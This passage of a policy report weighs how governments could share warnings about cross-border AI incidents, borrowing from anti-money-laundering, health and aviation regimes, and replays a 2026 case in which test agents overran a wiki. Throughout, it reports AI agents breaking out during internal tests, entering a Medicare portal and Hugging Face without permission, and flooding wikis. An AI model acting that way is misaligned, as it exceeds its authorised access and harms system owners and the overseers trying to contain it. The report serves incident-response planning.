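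**Markets** are the most plausible source of pressure on a large American developer, because it wants customers abroad. But the import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would be very hard to apply, because a customs officer can't tell by looking at a pump whether its Danish manufacturer wrote the software with an American coding assistant. They concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

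Acting against the company would be simpler than acting against a country. The FATF lists countries partly because there are far too many banks for it to judge each one, but there are few leading AI developers. The European Commission already has the power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Australia alone has much less influence, so smaller countries might agree to apply the same conditions. A developer would then have a commercial reason to answer a warning from any of them.

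The FIUs' main penalty, exclusion from the exchange of intelligence, would work badly for AI incidents. When the Egmont Group suspended Nigeria, other countries could withhold their bank information with fairly little harm. If an AI network stopped warning a member that had broken its rules, patients in that country's hospitals would be at risk, and an agent might use the hospitals' computers to reach other countries. The network could exclude the member from meetings and detailed technical reports but should still send it urgent warnings.

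None of these levers has the reach of access to dollar payments. Restricting market access could put real pressure on individual developers, but nothing in the evidence suggests that a grey list of countries would work for AI.

### Governments don't agree on what an incident is

United Nations conventions gave governments a common definition of money laundering, and the FATF built its standards on it. Governments have no common definition of an AI incident. Gomez and colleagues cite OECD work that found definitions differ on whether an incident requires actual harm and whether near misses count. EU and California laws already differ on whether actual harm is required.

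Incident reporting rules also vary across other countries. Schwab and colleagues counted 27 provisions in force on reporting serious incidents across 20 "middle powers", and the triggers for reporting differed. The World Internet Conference defines an incident as an event that directly or indirectly causes consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringed rights or lost property. That definition leaves out near misses, although the same document treats sharing them as part of a country's readiness. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

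Countries agree less about laundering than they appear to, because they still differ on which underlying crimes count. Financial intelligence units work around this by exchanging information about suspicious money before anyone has settled which law the suspect broke. AI incident units could do much the same with a shared list of events to report, even while their national laws differed.

The International Health Regulations show how to write such a list. Countries must always notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza. For other events, officials ask four questions:

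- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. Each country has a contact point that the WHO can reach at any time. The WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources by asking the country for confirmation, and the country should send a first reply within 24 hours.

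This rule suits AI incidents well. The list of events that countries must always report could include an agent entering an outside system without permission and the theft of a powerful model's parameters. For more unusual events, such as a swarm of agents taking over a wiki, officials could ask whether the behaviour was unexpected and whether it might appear in other countries. The DseWiki incident would have met both tests, even though nobody was hurt and the damage was hard to price.

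Compliance has been mixed. On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for information the next day, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. Officials can also postpone the deadline for a country's own notification, because it begins only when they assess the event, and they can delay the assessment. Deadlines for developers have a similar weakness.

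Prompt reporting can also hurt the country that reports. South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Similarly, if a government warned others about a local developer's runaway agent, they might block all of the developer's products. Members of an AI network should agree to keep emergency restrictions narrow and temporary, because otherwise governments will have a good reason to delay reporting.

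Countries could therefore begin exchanging warnings without a common definition, using a short list and a few questions. These would not be enough to compare countries' incident statistics.

### Choosing a precedent for each job

Ansari judged financial monitoring the closest model for overseeing AI in use, but found that no existing regime fits exactly. No regime fits incident response exactly either, so governments should choose a precedent for each function separately.

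| Function | What money-laundering cooperation offers | How well it fits AI incidents | Precedent that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on common rules | A small group that can revise its standards without a treaty | Well, if affected countries have a say | None needed |
| Deciding what to report | Reports based on suspicion, before proof | Partly; the idea of early reporting carries over, but the triggers must be new | Health regulations: a fixed list and four questions |
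| Reporting by companies | A duty to report customers, with a safe harbour | Well for misuse by customers; poorly for a developer's own failures | Aviation: confidential reports and limited immunity |
| Warning other countries | Voluntary disclosures between FIUs | Partly; nothing obliges a unit to send an urgent warning | Nuclear convention and health regulations: a duty to notify |
| Exchanging secret information | Limits on purpose, recipients and further sharing | Very well, with stricter limits on unrepaired flaws | None needed |
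| Stopping harm in progress | Emergency holds on payments | Well for agents on hosted systems; not at all for copied parameters | Nuclear convention, for warning people about what nobody can recall |
| Finding the cause | Analysis aimed at crimes and suspects | Poorly | Aviation: independent investigation without blame |
| Checking countries' readiness | Peer evaluations of some 200 jurisdictions | Partly; a simple test for all, and closer review for a few | None; test messages would suit AI better |
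| Putting pressure on those who fall short | Public lists backed by fear of losing access to banks | Poorly for countries; market access may work on developers | Aviation: access to markets that depends on safety oversight |

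## What is being built for AI incidents, and how would a borrowed design work?

Since September 2026, governments have agreed to open one new channel for AI incidents, signed a declaration that promises more, and called for wider agreements. Little of this borrows from financial intelligence. That is slightly surprising, because the US Treasury leads the American side of the most important channel and includes FinCEN, which has long exchanged secrets with foreign counterparts.

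### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to start government talks on AI. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* relayed a Reuters report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the US side. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Reuters he expected the first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model.

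On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. Economic officials had discussed early warnings beforehand in New York, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the proposed system would cover incidents that threaten national security. Most known incidents of 2026 would probably have fallen below that threshold.

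The two governments use different names for the incidents they would report. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House refers to "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese version refers to "AI incidents". The difference is probably harmless, but the channel will work only if both sides count the same events as incidents.

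In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let the two governments alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that he expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* notes that the public statements omit details such as who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify and what either side should do after an alert.

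The presidents met again in Shenzhen later that month. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By early December there was still no public sign that the incident channel was running. Trump and Xi may meet again this year, at the G20 summit in Miami.

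The best argument for the channel is that one side could mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche makes this argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to a summary in EconoTimes, and cites Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model. A Chinese scholar has the same worry, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

Suppose an AI agent being tested in California gets into a Chinese power company's control system during a week of tension over Taiwan. The company's engineers see an intrusion from American internet addresses. If Washington sends a warning within the hour, it can list those addresses, the times and the password the agent used, and the engineers can check them against their own records. A match would prove that Washington knew about the intrusion, but not that it was an accident. Beijing would have more reason to believe it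 was an accident if the warning came before Beijing had complained and the intrusion then stopped. Officials who waited until they were sure what had happened would lose most of that advantage.

The American and Chinese governments opened an earlier channel on AI with a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the channel did not survive the change of American administration, mainly because of how it was staffed.

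Financial intelligence units (FIUs) are less exposed to this problem because they are permanent agencies. An analyst in Madrid can write to Singapore's unit the day after an election in either country, and someone there will be responsible for answering. The new channel would be more durable if each government gave it to a permanent office with engineers on call. FinCEN would be a poor choice because its staff specialize in finance rather than AI.

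Other critics doubt that the two governments trust each other enough. Lim and Kok mention accusations of AI theft, and Brookings lists unresolved disputes over chip exports, open-source models and China's access to American models. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, has said cooperation might start with sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. The Chinese scholar calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow projects, such as joint exercises and communication about incidents.

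They are probably right to keep their aims modest. FinCEN needs only a few facts to ask a foreign financial intelligence unit to stop a stolen payment, and a warning about an escaped agent need not contain many more. But Austria and Australia would have learned nothing from even a perfect communication channel between Washington and Beijing.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, many by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day, adds Britain,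 Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new signatures, which would explain the extra countries but not the missing company.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face signed the Paris Call. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Austria and Australia are not named in either group. The signatories therefore include the developer from the DseWiki and Medicare cases, but none of the three governments most directly concerned.

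Parts of the declaration would have helped in 2026. The developers commit to having ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", which is when the known breakouts happened. The signatories also want to share news of "precursor signals" of serious harm, whereas the EU AI Act requires reports only after harm has occurred. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees.

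The promises on alerts are weaker. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" and say they should build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. But they commit only in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They recognise the value of "exploring whether" a mechanism for cooperation would help. They name no office to receive an alert and set no deadline for sending one. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and on incidents that seems right. The FATF's recommendations were not legally binding either, but its members agreed to review one another's compliance, and the Paris Call has no such procedure.

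### Common forms and larger ambitions

Two older efforts could supply parts of a response system. One is the international network of AI safety institutes that governments founded in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members mostly work on how to test models. The Paris Call proposes that the network make test results easier to compare, but gives it no part in alerts.

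Shankar hoped the institutes would learn from how FIUs cooperate. The United States and Australia were founding members of the network, yet OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal went to a public inbox. Australia's institute heard about it days later from inside the government. The institutes know one another and employ people who understand the technology, so they would be sensible places to put AI incident units. Governments would have to give them night staff and legal powers that most testing bodies don't need.

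The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025). If countries used them, researchers could compare cases from Brazil and Japan without first working out whether the two governments meant the same thing. The framework does not oblige anyone to send a report, and 29 criteria are too many for an emergency. They would be better suited to the full account that a developer writes afterwards.

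The two latest initiatives are still proposals. On 23 November, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. A week later, the British Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would include disclosure of risks and incidents, human oversight, and independent checks. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China.

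| Initiative | Who takes part | What it offers for incidents | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China channel | The two governments | A direct line for alerts about serious incidents | Published details of staff, threshold, deadline and follow-up |
| Paris Call | Six or nine governments, depending on the list, and nine or ten companies | An aim of rapid alerts and a shared classification; shutdown mechanisms at developers | Contact points and deadlines; the US, China, Google and Meta |
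| Network of safety institutes | Government testing bodies | Experts who already work together | A stated role in live incidents |
| OECD framework | Any country that wants to use it | A common way to describe an incident | A duty to report and someone to receive the report |
| Manchester Compact | Britain, as proposer | Disclosure of incidents | An agreed text and signatories |
| UN framework | The Secretary-General, as proposer | Possibly a place for common rules | An agreed text and signatories |

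### Proposals from researchers

The Future Society, a policy organisation, has made the most direct case for filling these gaps. Its 2026 report proposes six pillars of infrastructure for cross-border incidents, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*. The argument starts from the claim that existing mechanisms for sharing information about such risks and responding to them are inadequate. The Medicare case supports that claim, because the warning took days to reach anyone who could use it even though the developer was willing to explain what had happened.

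Alejandro Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) focuses on the developer's home government. Companies would have to notify a government agency of an incident within 24 hours, and the agency would then help decide how the companies should change their safety procedures. Ortega bases this design on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research, not on financial rules.

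A 24-hour rule would be much stricter than most of those now in force. But it still depends on the developer noticing the incident, and it covers only the developer's report to a government, not what that government tells other countries. If OpenAI had told the US government about the Medicare breach on 12 August, when it had the breach on record, an American official would still have needed a reason to tell the Australian government and a contact there.

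Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, focus more on timing and want protocols ready before the next crisis. Their example is Chernobyl, but the FATF's history also supports their argument. The FATF could act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks because its members already had a body in which to agree, but it took 15 years to drop the hurried wording that cast suspicion on charities. Officials who draft an AI protocol before a crisis have a better chance of noticing whom it would hurt.

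One objection to preparing in this way is that a protocol can assume the wrong kind of incident. A protocol written in 2025 might well have assumed that an incident would begin with a customer misusing a released model, but the main incidents of 2026 began inside developers' own tests. Exercises help expose such assumptions, and running them jointly or in parallel, as the Chinese scholar suggested, would be an easy way to begin.

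### Replaying DseWiki

None of these proposals has had a real test. DseWiki, the Austrian-run site where OpenAI's agents left one another notes from 11 May to 2 July, is a useful case for trying out a design borrowed from finance. In the illustration that follows, the offices, deadlines and limits are invented, as is the moderator's request for help, which starts the process.

Suppose Austria and the United States each have an AI incident unit, and they exchange information under rules like the Egmont Group's. A separate emergency line connects the units' duty officers with an engineer at every large developer. The AI Office in Brussels is solely responsible for deciding whether a developer must stop, but if it misses its deadline, Austria may decide instead. On Saturday 16 May, at 8 pm, the moderator gives up deleting pages and fills in a form on the Vienna unit's website.

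| Illustrative step | Sender and recipient | Minimum facts | Limit on use | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | Moderator to Vienna unit | The site's address, when the edits began, three sample pages, the editors' internet addresses, a phone number | Finding and stopping the source; the moderator's name stays in Vienna | Unit replies within 1 hour |
| 2. Emergency alert | Vienna unit to Washington unit and AI Office | Samples, addresses and times; the agents' claim to be OpenAI's | Washington may pass it to OpenAI but nobody else | 1 hour after step 1 |
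| 3. Request to stop | Washington unit to OpenAI's duty engineer | The same facts, with an instruction to preserve all records | Searching logs and stopping the agents | 2 hours after step 2 |
| 4. First answer | OpenAI to Washington unit, which forwards it to Vienna and the AI Office | "Ours", "not ours" or "still checking"; whether the agents have stopped | Vienna may tell the wiki's owner and moderator; details of the test stay with the authorities | 4 hours after step 3 |
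| 5. Decision, if the agents are still active | AI Office to OpenAI | What must stop, and why | Covers only these agents; expires after 3 days unless renewed | 24 hours after step 2; then Austria may decide |
| 6. Warning | Vienna unit to all other units | What the edits look like; no developer's name | Units may warn website operators but not publish | 24 hours after step 2 |
| 7. Full account | OpenAI to AI Office, with copies to both units | Cause, other sites affected, when staff first knew, relevant logs | Learning and enforcement; anyone else needs OpenAI's or the AI Office's consent | 15 days after step 4 |

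If everyone uses all the time allowed, Vienna sends its alert by 10 pm and OpenAI's engineer has it by midnight, which is 3 pm in San Francisco. The first answer arrives by 4 am on Sunday. If the engineer finds the agents and stops them, the episode ends more than six weeks earlier than it did. The Austrian authorities also learn whose agents they were more than three months before OpenAI publicly confirmed it.

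A wiki is a marginal case for an emergency line because nobody was in danger. If a hospital called at the same time, the duty officer should leave the wiki until Monday. The reasons for acting on Saturday are that the damage was continuing, only the developer could stop it at the source, and the behaviour was new enough that it might be happening elsewhere. The agents did use five other wikis, and step 6 would have given the operators of those sites a description to check against their own logs.

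Several details come from the FIUs. The Vienna unit names OpenAI as a recipient in its first message, so Washington doesn't have to write back for permission. Each message states its purpose, and the emergency request is much shorter than the later account. If the duty officer had to collect everything in step 7 before sending step 2, the emergency request would not go out until Tuesday at the earliest.

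Banks may not tip off a customer, who might destroy the evidence. This design differs because the Washington unit has to tell the suspect quickly, since the suspect is the developer and only the developer can stop the agents. To protect the evidence, step 3 includes an instruction to preserve records, and the AI Office receives the alert before OpenAI does.

The second difference concerns reciprocity, which FIUs may insist on. Austria has no developer of OpenAI's size, so it would ask the United States for far more than the United States asked of it. The units should not require reciprocity on the emergency line, or the countries that most need the line will get help last.

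### Where it would still have failed

The AI Office could not have enforced step 5 in May 2026, because its powers over developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August. Lawyers still dispute whether the Act covers models being tested internally. Austria's fallback power doesn't exist, and no American law clearly requires a developer to respond at step 3. Governments could run most of the exchange without a treaty, but they would need legislation to compel the developer to do anything.

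OpenAI might also have wrongly answered "not ours", which would have been believable because anyone can sign a wiki post with a company's name. That could have been an honest mistake, given how long OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach in its own records. Four hours may therefore be enough to stop an agent whose job number the engineer already has, but not to find one among all the others. In the Danske Bank case, supervisors relied on a headquarters that was repeating its branch's false assurances. The Washington unit would need the power and the staff to check OpenAI's logs itself.

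The replay also assumes that the developer is in a participating country. If the agents had come from a laboratory in Shanghai, Vienna would have had nobody to alert at step 2, because the planned American channel to Beijing is only for American use. If somebody had run an open-weight model on a private computer, there might have been no engineer to call.

Ordinary spam would also make serious reports harder to spot. Open wikis constantly attract automated vandalism, and most moderators who complain to an AI incident unit will be reporting a simple advertising program. A tired duty officer could easily file the DseWiki report with the rest. The agents' description of themselves as OpenAI's would have helped it stand out, but the next swarm may not say whose it is.

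The most doubtful assumption is that the moderator, a volunteer, would send a report. Website operators would have to know that the incident unit existed and that it wanted reports of puzzling events as well as proven incidents.

Without the moderator, somebody at OpenAI would have had to start the process. Some employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks before the news agency published its story. But if the company doesn't report an incident, the units in Vienna and Washington have no information to exchange. An employee could still write to one of the units in confidence, which is a good reason to open the whistleblower channels in the Paris Call to people in other countries.

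In the Medicare case, neither the Australian agency nor OpenAI seems to have known for 54 days that an AI agent had been in the portal. Even with an excellent emergency line, an incident unit in Canberra would have received no call during that time.
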